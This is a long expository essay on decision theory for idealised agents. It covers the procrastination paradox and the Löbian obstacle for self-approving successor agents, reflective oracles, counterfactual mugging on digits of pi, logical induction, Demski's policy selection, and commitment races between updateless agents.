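The commenter saw no reason for a definition of fairness to exclude a problem that some theory might solve without doing worse elsewhere. Leong suspected that doing well here would mean doing badly on other problems. The commenter replied that if one theory does well here and another does well elsewhere, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and use the appropriate theory, and that this combined procedure would itself be a decision theory that does well on both. Leong said he was already drafting something similar,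 which would count some rewards for an agent's internal workings as fair. The commenter's argument is persuasive only if the agent can recognise the problem in a way that the weak predictor can follow. If recognising it takes too much computation, the combined theory falls in the last row of the table.

The problem looks fairer when it is repeated over many rounds and the predictor learns from the agent's past acts, because two agents that act alike will eventually get the same predictions, whatever their code. In the simplest case, the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last act, and the agent values a dollar in the next round at d dollars now. One-boxing costs $1,000 now and puts $1,000,000 in the next round's box, so it is worthwhile if d is above 0.001. The causal rule also favors one-boxing in that case, because each act causes the next prediction.

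This doesn't settle the original problem, which has only one round. Even in a series, an agent that knows which round is last two-boxes in that round, because it has no later reward to protect. If the predictor foresees this, it leaves that round's box empty whatever the agent did earlier. The agent then has no reason to one-box in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

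One suggestion for a single round is that the agent spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind, trying to do well in each one separately. It might learn that deciding early gives better results when the predictor is slow. But it could learn this too late for the predictor to take it into account, and then its best option would be to take both boxes.

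## The procrastination paradox, from 2013

An agent that simulates its predictor goes wrong once it treats the prediction as fixed. In the procrastination paradox, an agent similarly treats its successors' behaviour as fixed. It proves that one of them will do a certain job, so it leaves the job to them. Each successor reasons the same way, so no agent ever does the job.

### The button

One agent acts at each of infinitely many steps, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and can either press a button or wait. An agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Every agent waits if it can prove that a later agent will press, and otherwise presses. This rule looks harmless, because an agent gains nothing by pressing if a later agent will press anyway.

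Suppose each agent also trusts that whatever the next agent proves is true. Agent 1 can then reason as follows.

1. Agent 2 follows the rule, so either it presses or it has proved that a later agent will press.
2. If agent 2 has proved this, then it is true.
3. So agent 2 or some later agent will press.
4. By the rule, agent 1 should wait.

Agent 2 can reason the same way about agent 3, and so on without end. Every agent waits and gets 0, although any of them could have got 1 by pressing.

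Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe the paradox using one agent that is repeatedly in exactly the same situation. They compare the agent to a person who always plans to do some piece of work later.

### Agents that approve their successors

The paradox came out of research on agents that rewrite their own code. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that create a successor only if they can prove that doing so serves their goal. They wanted designs that "tile", meaning that an agent can approve a successor that reasons as it does, the successor can approve another, and so on. Yudkowsky described the paradox in a short technical note, which appears in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where several of these authors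 worked. According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, participants wrote up the seven reports quickly, during or just after a workshop on 14–20 December.

The agent in Fallenstein and Soares's model has a default act for each situation. A component called the suggester can propose a different act, along with a proof that this act is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and performs the act if the proof is valid, so it can use a clever suggester without fully trusting it. In the button problem, pressing is the default, so the agent waits only if it has a proof that waiting is at least as good. Waiting leaves an identical agent in charge at the next step, so the agent has to approve that copy just as it would approve a rewritten version of itself.

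The agent could justify approving the copy by arguing that the copy acts only on valid proofs, and that whatever the theory they share proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, no consistent theory can prove that everything it proves is true. A theory that assumes this about itself as an axiom is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the agent's default policy is the worst one possible. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

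In the button problem, the obstacle is useful. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't prove that its copy's proofs are reliable, so it has no proof in favour of waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. An agent needs enough trust to approve an obviously safe successor, but not so much that it never presses the button.

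The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as a system that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine's default is to carry on as it is, so it has to prove that a rewrite would be better than carrying on. But it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine might later "prove" that some other policy is best, and happen to be right. So it can't prove that any rewrite beats carrying on.

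### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way for agents to trust their successors without any theory having to prove that its own theorems are true. They constructed an infinite sequence of theories T₁, T₂, T₃, …, each of which extends Peano arithmetic and proves that everything provable in the next one is true. Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound, meaning that they prove some false statements.

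The button problem gives an example of such a statement. Suppose agent n reasons in Tₙ, and let Pₙ be "some agent after agent n presses".

1. From the agents' code, Tₙ proves that agent n + 1 either presses or has a proof of Pₙ₊₁ in Tₙ₊₁.
2. By the trust axiom, Tₙ proves that if Pₙ₊₁ is provable in Tₙ₊₁, then Pₙ₊₁ is true.
3. If agent n + 1 presses, Pₙ is true. If Pₙ₊₁ is true, Pₙ is true as well, because an agent after n + 1 is also after n.
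4. So Tₙ proves Pₙ, and agent n waits.

This holds for every n, so nobody presses and every Pₙ is false.

T₁ can't expose the mistake by checking the agents one by one. Agent 2 acts on a proof of finite length, which T₁ can check, so T₁ proves that agent 2 waits. It can prove the same about agent 3, agent 4 and any other particular agent. T₁ also proves that one of them presses, but deriving a contradiction would require combining the theorems about all the agents, and a proof can include only finitely many. However many agents a proof covers, a later one might still press.

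### The same failure with probabilities

Agents that reason probabilistically can still procrastinate, even though they avoid the Löbian obstacle. Such an agent can be very confident in its successor without proving that the successor is reliable, and Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to it. Paul Christiano and others had designed a logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the paradox affects this logic in almost the same form.

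Jessica Taylor later gave a simpler demonstration with reflective oracles. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced them so that game theory could treat other players as an ordinary part of the environment. If the players are ordinary programs, each may need to predict the others, and a program can be written to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle must say yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random, which prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with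 probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. This is consistent only if the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle answers at random.

Taylor's version has two programs for each step i. Aᵢ is the agent, and it outputs 1 if it presses. Bᵢ outputs 1 if agent i or a later agent presses. Writing O for the oracle's answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the programs are

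Aᵢ = 1 − O(Bᵢ₊₁, 1)

Bᵢ = Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁

The first line means the agent must press if the probability of a later press is below 1. If that probability is 1, the oracle can answer either way, so the agent may press or wait.

Bᵢ would never finish if it ran Bᵢ₊₁ directly, because Bᵢ₊₁ would run Bᵢ₊₂, and so on. Bᵢ instead uses the oracle to produce a random bit with the right probability of being 1. It queries the oracle on whether this probability is greater than 1/2, then tosses a coin. On heads, it stops and outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it queries the oracle about 3/4 if the answer was yes or 1/4 if it was no, and tosses again. It needs two queries on average.

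Now let bᵢ be the probability that Bᵢ outputs 1, and suppose that bᵢ is below 1 at some step.

1. An eventual press after step i is also an eventual press from step i onwards, so bᵢ₊₁ can't be greater than bᵢ. It is therefore below 1 too.
2. The oracle must then answer no, so agent i presses.
3. If agent i presses, bᵢ is 1, which contradicts the supposition.

So bᵢ is 1 at every step, and the oracle treats an eventual press as certain. But once bᵢ₊₁ is 1, bᵢ is also 1 whether or not agent i presses. All the agents can therefore wait without violating either equation, because each probability of 1 follows from the next. Unlike the agents in the proof version, these agents don't have to wait. They might all press, but the theory doesn't require them to.

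### Is this only recursion without a base case?

One commenter on Taylor's post thought the paradox was an ordinary mistake about recursion. In a recursive argument, each case depends on another, and the chain has to end in a case that doesn't depend on any other. The agents show that the button is pressed at one step if it is pressed at a later step, but they never reach a step where somebody presses it. The commenter added that someone will press it if the chain of successors has an end, for example because the universe is finite.

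Another commenter doubted that agents could defer a task endlessly in real life, and asked whether infinity was the real cause of the problem. Some similar puzzles don't involve trust. In one from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent's winnings grow as long as a coin keeps landing heads. If the agent hasn't quit before the first tails, it loses everything and pays a penalty. An agent that never quits can seem to have an infinite expected gain, but it is sure to lose when the coin lands tails.

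Taylor agreed that the problem arises because each agent can leave pressing the button to the next forever, but explained why it matters for designing agents. It would be useful to have an endless sequence of AI systems, each of which trusts the next to make good decisions. The button problem shows that a system with this kind of trust can prove that someone will press the button even though nobody ever does. Agents that press the button are easy to build, but the known ones lack this trust.

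I think the first commenter correctly identifies what is missing, and Taylor's reply still holds. The trust axiom lets each agent conclude that someone will press the button, so the agent has no reason to look for a base case. A finite universe doesn't help if the end comes without warning, because the last agent will wait for a successor that never arrives.

### An end, or a limit on trust

If the agents know that step 100 is the last, agent 100 presses the button because no later agent can. The other 99 correctly wait. If the agents don't know which step is the last, but each step has a 1% chance of being it, waiting is worth at most 0.99 and pressing is worth 1, so an agent that maximises expected utility presses at once.

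Even if time has no end, an agent's trust in its successors can run out. Fallenstein and Soares describe a method from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that starts with T₀ = ZFC. T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven steps the agent uses T₀ and can't trust a successor to press the button, so it presses the button itself. It also can't use this argument to approve any further rewrites, however useful.

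*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also limits trust in a successor to a bounded period. It proposes that self-improving AI systems rely on this approximate trust instead of exact proofs about themselves.

Fallenstein's 2013 note keeps the chain endless but limits the claims on which the agents trust each other. In this chain, Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". For any particular n, the "if" part can be proved in Peano arithmetic, so each theory proves that the next is consistent. But the "if" part can't be proved there for all n at once, because that would mean proving that ZFC is consistent. The theories are sound as long as ZFC is consistent.

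A theory that proves its successor consistent can also prove that any statement of the form "for every x, this checkable property holds" is true if the successor proves it. If the successor proved a false statement of this form, there would be a counterexample that arithmetic could verify, so the successor would also prove the statement's negation and be inconsistent. Fallenstein gives the example of the goal "do not destroy the world", which says that the world still exists at every time. "Someone will press the button" isn't covered, because it says that something happens at some time, and no finite amount of checking can refute that.

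The waiting rule also becomes safe if the agents' theories are sound. If every agent waited, each would have proved the false statement that a later agent presses. A sound theory proves no false statements, so at least one agent presses.

One reader thought any such chain was useless because its theories can be collapsed into a single one. Fallenstein agreed that the first theory proves everything the later ones prove, but answered that this is no reason to avoid the later ones. For every sound theory there is a stronger one, so the same argument would rule out using any sound theory. The chain is useful because an agent that uses the first theory can approve a successor that uses the second, but not one that uses the first.

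### Changing the utility function

Discounting gives the agents a reason to press immediately. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of pressing by 0.9. Pressing now is worth 1 and leaving it to the next agent is worth at most 0.9, so an agent presses even if it trusts its successors completely.

Discounting also extends the kind of trust that Fallenstein's chain allows. If an agent adds up its utility over all future steps, with a maximum of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps can contribute only about 0.5% of the maximum total. Fallenstein and Soares use limits like this to rewrite "this act has at least as much discounted utility as the default" as a claim about every finite stretch of time. The claim then has the "for every" form, so an agent can trust its successor's proofs of it indefinitely.

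More generally, Fallenstein suggested requiring that sufficiently late acts make only a small difference to utility. The button problem violates this condition, since a first press at step one million still raises utility from 0 to 1. Taylor thought one could probably prove that agents with reflective oracles do well under the condition, but wasn't sure that people's preferences satisfy it. Taylor asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died could be almost as good as one that lasted forever, provided it lasted long enough.

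Another commenter proposed a weaker condition that seems to meet this worry. It allows utility to jump up, but not down, when a delay becomes infinite. Postponing the end of civilisation forever can therefore be much better than postponing it for any finite time. The condition still rules out the button's utility, which is 1 for any finite delay and 0 if the agents delay forever. This excludes the case where procrastination is harmful, but a designer who wants someone to press the button at some point, and doesn't care when, has to express that wish differently.

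### A small chance of pressing

Agents that choose partly at random can avoid the paradox without changing their goal. If each agent presses with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one has pressed is 63% after 100 steps and 99.3% after 500. Over infinitely many steps, the probability of a press is 1, so an agent is right to expect one. But this can fail if the probability of pressing shrinks too fast from one agent to the next. If the agents press with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, these probabilities add up to 1/2, so there is at least a 50% chance that nobody ever presses.

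One proposal for planning agents gives each act a probability proportional to p(a) × e^(α × EU(a)), where p(a) is the act's base weight and α measures how strongly the agent favours better acts. With equal base weights, an agent in the button problem presses at least half the time, because waiting is never worth more than pressing. The chance that ten agents in a row all wait is then at most 1 in 1,024. The proposal's own argument for expecting a press is slightly different. Each agent knows its successor might fail to press, so it has some reason to press the button itself.

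### Weaver's assertibility predicate

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, by the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013), is about agents that trust proofs too little. Weaver imagines a machine that may perform an act only after it has proved a certain statement A, and describes four situations in which the machine should be able to act but can't.

- An assistant that uses the same theory reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that A is provable, but it can't conclude that A is true without checking the whole proof itself.
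- The machine proves that a proof of A exists, but the proof is too long to write out.
- A says that something holds for every number. The machine proves that each instance of A is provable, but can't combine them into a proof of A.
- The machine proves "A is true or A is provable". Either alternative ought to be enough, but the machine can't tell which one holds.

A designer could fix the first two cases by letting the machine act on a proof that A is provable, but this doesn't help with the others. Weaver therefore adds a predicate, "is assertible", which means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. Under one of its axioms, if A is true, then A is assertible. The reverse, "if A is assertible, then A is true", is not an axiom, because it would guarantee the conclusion of every justification, including those that rely on that same axiom. For statements about assertibility,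 Weaver also drops the rule that every statement is either true or false.

The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. In the fourth case, A is assertible if it is true and also if it is provable, so the machine can prove that A is assertible and act on that. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

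The safety theorem applies to the button, although none of the four situations involves a machine that puts a job off. Suppose each agent waits only if it proves, in Weaver's system, that a later press is assertible. If they all waited, they would have proved that a false statement of arithmetic was assertible, which the theorem rules out, so at least one agent presses the button. However, an agent can never go from "my successor's conclusion is assertible" to "my successor's conclusion is true", the step that made waiting look safe.

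The usual logics of knowledge and belief have the same difficulty with trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that they become contradictory if agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements.

### Always wait or press now

Most of these remedies change what the agents believe about their successors or how they value a late press. One can also question how the agents compare their options. Each agent treats its successor's behaviour as given and checks whether pressing would add anything. But if all the agents run the same code in the same situation, one computation determines what they all do, as with Yudkowsky and Soares's twins. An agent considering waiting should therefore suppose that its successors wait too.

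*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* applies a similar idea to an older "procrastinator paradox". A sender has to get one bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages. In each round, it sends the bit unless it believes that the receiver would eventually learn the bit even if the sender skipped that round. If the sender assumes that it would send the bit later, it can skip every round. The paper solves this by assuming that an act not done now will never be done, so the sender sends the bit in every round.

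The following comparison of policies for the button is my own.

| Policy that every agent follows | Result | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | Nobody presses | 0 |
| Press now | Agent 1 presses | 1 |
| Press with probability 0.01 | Someone presses, after 100 steps on average | 1 |

An agent that chooses among these policies won't choose to always wait, even if its goals don't discount the future and it doesn't assume that time will end. In terms of updateless decision theory, the world program calls the same agent with the same input at every step, so the output "wait" gives a utility of 0.

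Comparing policies works only if the agent can correctly determine what each one leads to. An agent with the trust axioms described earlier would still prove that someone presses, and it could use this false theorem to give "always wait" a utility of 1. The comparison is also less useful for the agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind, whose successors may have different code and more ability. An agent of this kind that waits can't assume that its successor will wait too.

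Some versions of the problem have no best policy. Suppose pressing at step n is worth 1 − 1/n and never pressing is worth 0. A press at step 2 is then worth 0.5, one at step 100 is worth 0.99, and a later press is always worth more. If the agents can't count steps, pressing with probability 0.01 at each step has an expected utility of about 0.953, and lowering the probability to 0.001 raises this to about 0.993. Lowering it further always helps unless it reaches zero, where the utility drops to 0. This resembles Eve's trouble with the apple, where taking one more piece is always better but taking them all is a disaster. An agent that can commit to a policy can get an expected utility as close to 1 as it likes, but it will know that a better policy was available.

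## Bets on mathematical facts and when to fix a policy, 2009 to 2026

An agent that follows updateless decision theory ignores its observations when it scores policies but uses everything it has calculated, so it loses to a predictor it can simulate. In September 2009, Nesov described a simpler case with the same difficulty. His *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, which the agent can calculate.

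### The mugging with a digit of pi

A predictor tells an agent that it has calculated the 10,000th decimal digit of pi and that the digit is 8. Because 8 is even, the predictor asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay on an even digit. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has credence 1/2 that it is even, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as if the predictor had tossed a fair coin.

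The two versions differ once the agent knows the answer. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but the 10,000th digit of pi could never have been odd. An agent that pays in the pi version therefore gives up money for the sake of a case it knows is impossible.

Nesov thinks this difference shouldn't matter. A commenter on a later post supported him with the example of a safe whose combination is the answer to a calculation. Someone who hasn't done the calculation is uncertain about both the contents of the safe, an ordinary fact, and the combination, a mathematical one. The two kinds of uncertainty feel the same and end at the same time. This is a good reason to treat them alike before the calculation is done, but it doesn't show that an agent should keep giving weight to an odd digit after finding an even one.

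The predictor's task is also harder to define. If the game uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if that digit were even. It can't simply run the agent's program. Suppose the program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. The agent would refuse every request, because requests come only on even digits, but on an odd digit the predictor would see the program pay and would hand over the $10,000. Nesov's predictor prevents this by replacing the program's check for an odd digit with the answer "no" before running it. The edited program refuses, so the predictor keeps the money.

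In the comments, Dai asked what such a predictor would do if the mugging depended on whether 0 is odd. Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a false arithmetic statement were true, because it depends on how the predictor edits the program. An agent that knew the editing method would want to rewrite its own code to suit that method, so no decision algorithm could be stable against every predictor of this kind. Nesov replied that an agent's knowledge of a distant digit comes from one procedure, which the predictor can replace. Editing the agent's knowledge that 1 is odd would be much harder, because that fact affects far more of its reasoning, but he thought it was the same kind of edit.

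A discussion in 2012 produced a more precise rule based on the length of proofs. The predictor looks for the shortest proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and accepts the statement with the shorter proof. If the digit is odd, both statements are true, because their "if" part is false. But a proof that uses the agent's code may be short, while one that first calculates a million digits of pi is long. One commenter objected that some digits might have very short calculations, and then the agent could lose the reward through no fault of its own. The reply was that a fact so easy to prove would be a poor substitute for a coin.

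Dai also noticed that an agent facing Nesov's predictor has an ordinary reason to pay. When the agent's check returns "even", either the digit is even, or it is odd and the agent is the edited copy that the predictor is running. The agent can't tell which, so it can pay without ignoring anything it knows. As with the simulation argument in Newcomb's problem, this reason disappears if the predictor uses proofs instead of running a copy.

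### How much mathematics an agent should ignore

Slepnev gave the main argument for paying in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (March 2012). The argument concerns an AI system that has to write a program.

1. The program will face the mugging with a digit of pi, and the system will receive its winnings. The system can't calculate the digit yet, but the program will be able to.
2. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked.
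3. Choosing the program is therefore the same as accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. A system with credence 1/2 in each accepts the bet, so it writes a program that pays.

If a theory recommends refusing to pay, an agent that follows it has reason to write a successor that follows a different theory. To avoid this, the agent would have to keep its early probabilities for mathematical statements forever, just as Dai's original agent keeps its prior over worlds. But by the time the agent is asked to pay, the digit may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, and it would be paying to benefit a copy of itself in a world as impossible as one where 2 + 2 = 5.

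One commenter thought the agent shouldn't pay, because calculations and observations give it different kinds of information. An updateless agent learns where it is among a fixed collection of possible worlds when it sees an empty box, but learns which worlds belong in the collection when it calculates a digit. The theory has no rule for revising the collection, so its success with bets on coins is weak evidence that it handles bets on digits correctly.

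Another comment distinguished the question "what kind of AI should I write?" from "what decision theory should I be following?" Slepnev's argument is a strong answer to the first question, but it is weaker for an agent that already knows the digit and never had a chance to write its successor. DiGiovanni takes the same position about a coin that has already landed.

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, also from March 2012, describes two agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. The millionth digit of pi is odd, so a predictor has given the paperclips agent control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the staples agent would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples agent now asks for control, arguing that before either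 of them knew the digit, they would have agreed to swap control, since a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is ten billion times better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰.

Dai asks how far back this reasoning goes if the paperclip agent should agree. The agent might also have to honour deals it would have made before it knew that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. Dai compares the case to two people building an AI together who want different things from it. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, or let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more about what each goal would require.

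Nesov first answered that both agents know the digit, so they can use it in any joint policy, and the paperclip agent should keep control. Dai then imagined that, before it could calculate the digit, that agent had a chance to replace itself with one that would hand over control. The replacement looked like a good deal. Nesov changed his mind more than once, then said he no longer knew the right decision, and Dai was similarly unsure. Nesov also thought the problem resembled agent simulates predictor, since the agent loses by taking too much information into account.

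By September 2013, Slepnev had a clearer idea of what a solution should do. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, an agent should pay in the mugging but still calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet. Slepnev and Paul Christiano designed an agent that gives weight to several theories, such as arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these two theories is inconsistent, but any proof of the contradiction is very long. The agent samples proofs in each theory, with probabilities that depend on their length, to estimate what would happen if it ran a given program. It then runs the program with the highest expected utility.

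The agent can use the digit because it chooses a program instead of an act. Suppose it can bet $100 at even odds on the digit's parity. A program that always bets on "even" wins in one theory and loses in the other, for an average of $0. A program that calculates the digit and bets on the answer wins $100 in both. In the mugging, a program that pays has the highest average. The agent can behave as Slepnev wanted in both cases if its designers give the theories suitable weights.

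### Logical induction

In 2016, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor published logical induction, a general method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It works like a simulated prediction market, where a share in each statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are programs, and a theorem prover gradually works through all possible proofs as they trade. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

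Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Nobody can calculate it, but a probability of 1/10 for each possible digit seems sensible. The market arrives at such probabilities because other prices would give some trader a safe profit. If shares in "this digit is a 7" stayed at $0.20 for one distant digit after another, a trader could sell a share in each and pay out only $0.10 on average. Similarly, if a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the prices come to reflect this long before the prover has checked each output.

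The market also prices statements about its own prices, and its earlier prices come to defer to its later ones. An agent can therefore use an early state of the market to decide how to use a later one. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, and the prices at any early step may be badly wrong.

### Choosing a policy early

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, turned this into a method for making decisions. Let Pₙ be the market's prices after n steps, and let f(n) be a much smaller number than n, such as log₂ n, which is about 20 when n is one million.

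1. The agent runs the market for f(n) steps.
2. It uses those early prices to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that takes the later prices Pₙ and returns an act.
3. It picks the policy with the highest estimate, except that it occasionally picks one at random, so that the market gets evidence about policies the agent would otherwise never try.
4. It runs the market to step n.
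5. It gives Pₙ to the chosen policy and performs the act that the policy returns.

The estimate in step 2 is E(U | policy = p), the early market's expectation of utility conditional on the agent choosing policy p. The agent is applying the evidential rule to policies while it still knows little.

In the mugging with a digit of pi, the price of "the digit is even" is about 0.5 at step f(n), so a policy of paying scores $4,950 and refusing scores $0. By step n the price may be 0 or 1, but the agent has already chosen to pay. If someone offers it an ordinary bet on the digit, the best policy is to use the later calculation and bet on whichever answer has the higher price in Pₙ.

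For agent simulates predictor, Demski supposes that the agent can run the market to step n and the predictor can run it only to an earlier step, g(n). The agent can therefore work out what the predictor will do. But the agent chooses its policy at step f(n), and if f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n), the predictor can repeat the calculation behind that choice and fill the box in response to the policy. At step f(n), the agent doesn't yet know what is in the box, and the market's estimate of the money there is higher if the policy is one-boxing. This dependence disappears when the agent computes the prediction, but by then it has already chosen its policy.

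Demski describes two ways the predictor might fill the box. In the first, the amount is proportional to the predictor's credence that the agent will one-box. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor knows this, the agent gets 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average, so the best policy is to one-box every time. In the second, the predictor puts in the full million if its credence is at least 95%. The agent does best by one-boxing with a probability just above 95%, which earns slightly less than $1,000,050 on average.

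The method also solves the five-and-ten problem, because the market eventually learns from the random choices what each bill is worth. It still fails at the troll bridge, because the early market eventually contains the proof that crossing is bad, and a slower f only delays this. Christiano doubted the argument and suggested checking it with a trader that holds 90% of the market's money and trades to make the agent cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears, that trader goes bankrupt immediately, but he agreed that the case needed more careful study.

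### When is early enough?

Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick", because everything depends on f and the theory gives no way to choose it. If f(n) is too large, the market has already calculated the digit or the prediction, and the agent refuses to pay or takes both boxes. If f(n) is too small, the prices are still chaotic, and the agent commits to a policy based on nonsense. An agent that should pay on easier digits of pi needs a slower-growing f, which means it has to take wilder possibilities seriously. Stuart Armstrong asked why the agent couldn't look for muggings at the start and settle them then. Demski replied that the market's first prices aren't good enough to recognise one.

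The right time to fix a policy can also depend on how someone writes down the problem. In another example, a gardener builds an agent only after examining its code and predicting that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Demski's agent plants flowers if it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists. If its designer has given it a camera feed or axioms about itself, it may know from the first step that it exists, and then it has no reason to plant anything.

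In a later comment, Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, so that the market at step f(f(n)) decides how to use the market at step f(n), which then decides how to use Pₙ. Martín Soto answered that more stages protect better against harmful knowledge but leave more power with the very early, very ignorant market. He argued that no general solution is possible, because "too early" and "too late" just mean that the agent has learned too little or too much. An agent can know which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them or started with a lucky prior.

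Soto's argument rules out a perfect rule for all cases, but an agent might still find that some kinds of knowledge are usually safe. Demski hopes to use human intuitions about which facts to ignore. He says an AI system that ignores too much could come under the control of beings that people don't think exist, and that it could lose the benefits of cooperating with agents that reason like it does if it ignores too little.

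Demski also argues that a designer outside a decision problem can substitute different agents and see how the outcome changes. An agent inside the problem can do something similar by going back to an earlier state in which it knew less. But the account of what depends on the agent varies with the earlier state chosen, and Demski sees no reason to call any one account correct.

### Races to commit

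The timing problem becomes more dangerous when several agents race to commit first. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel first beats an opponent who is still deciding. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), quote an earlier essay on this "commitment races problem". The essay argues that agents have a reason to commit much sooner than would otherwise be wise, while they still know little.

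The race can start before either agent has seen the other do anything. An agent that thinks carefully about its opponent may work out that the opponent will dare, which makes swerving its best response. If the opponent can foresee this, it has a reason to dare. An agent that worries about this may stop thinking and commit to daring at once, and if both agents do so, they crash.

In 2024, Soto made this a central part of a wider argument that agents can't escape the trade-off between learning and keeping a strategic advantage. An agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on all the facts, the agent has already lost the advantage of ignoring them, and if it doesn't, the agent is following a policy that it fixed in ignorance.

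Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent should never need to remain ignorant. It responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted, so learning can't harm it unless another agent punishes it for knowing something. This is true of an agent that already has a good policy. Soto's difficulty arises earlier, when the agent has to choose a policy without knowing enough to choose well.

Early commitment isn't always an advantage either. It works only if the other agent can predict it better than chance, and an agent in a conflict can make itself hard to predict, for example by basing its choice on a random number. Soto adds that committing to dare is a gamble on the prior that does well against timid opponents and badly against stubborn ones. Agents that wait and respond may lose many small advantages and still outlast those that commit to dare.

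Macé and colleagues focus mainly on possibilities that an agent had not thought of when it committed. In their example, Alice plays chicken against a predictor that moves first. An ordinary predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would dare no matter what it does, and dares if it foresees that she would give way. A "crazy" predictor always dares. The table shows Alice's utility.

| Alice's policy if the predictor dares | Ordinary predictor | Crazy predictor |
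|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

If Alice has credence p that the predictor is crazy, daring is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if p is above 0.1. But she might commit to daring before it occurs to her that the predictor could be crazy, and think of this only after she sees the predictor dare.

A closed-minded agent sticks to its commitment anyway. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with, had it thought of everything it can think of now, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides that she should have given each kind of predictor a probability of 1/2, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. She changes her prior because it left something out, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would change it merely because the predictor dared.

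An ordinary predictor can exploit this by daring so that Alice thinks of the crazy predictor. She then swerves and gets −1, while a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent can't both follow the best policy by its improved prior and be safe from such exploitation. They prefer the best policy and accept the exploitation. That seems reasonable when the missing possibility is likely, but an open-minded agent gives up some of the strategic advantage of commitment.

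### Making updateless agents learn

Dai also had growing doubts about updateless decision theory, writing in 2023 that it might not be on the right track and that work on it had replaced one open problem with many. For example, people seem to care specially about themselves, but such preferences are unstable. An agent about to be copied may not mind which copy gets a prize, but each copy will later want it for itself. The theory avoids this conflict only by assuming that the agent's utility function covers whole worlds and has no special place for "me".

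Diffractor, a LessWrong contributor who had worked with Demski and Soto, tried to make the theory practical in *UDT1.01* (2024), a ten-part series that gives an algorithm in its eighth part. The series starts from the problem that an agent that acts repeatedly soon has too many whole policies to compare. With two possible acts and two possible observations at each step, it has more than two billion policies over five steps and a 308-digit number of them over ten.

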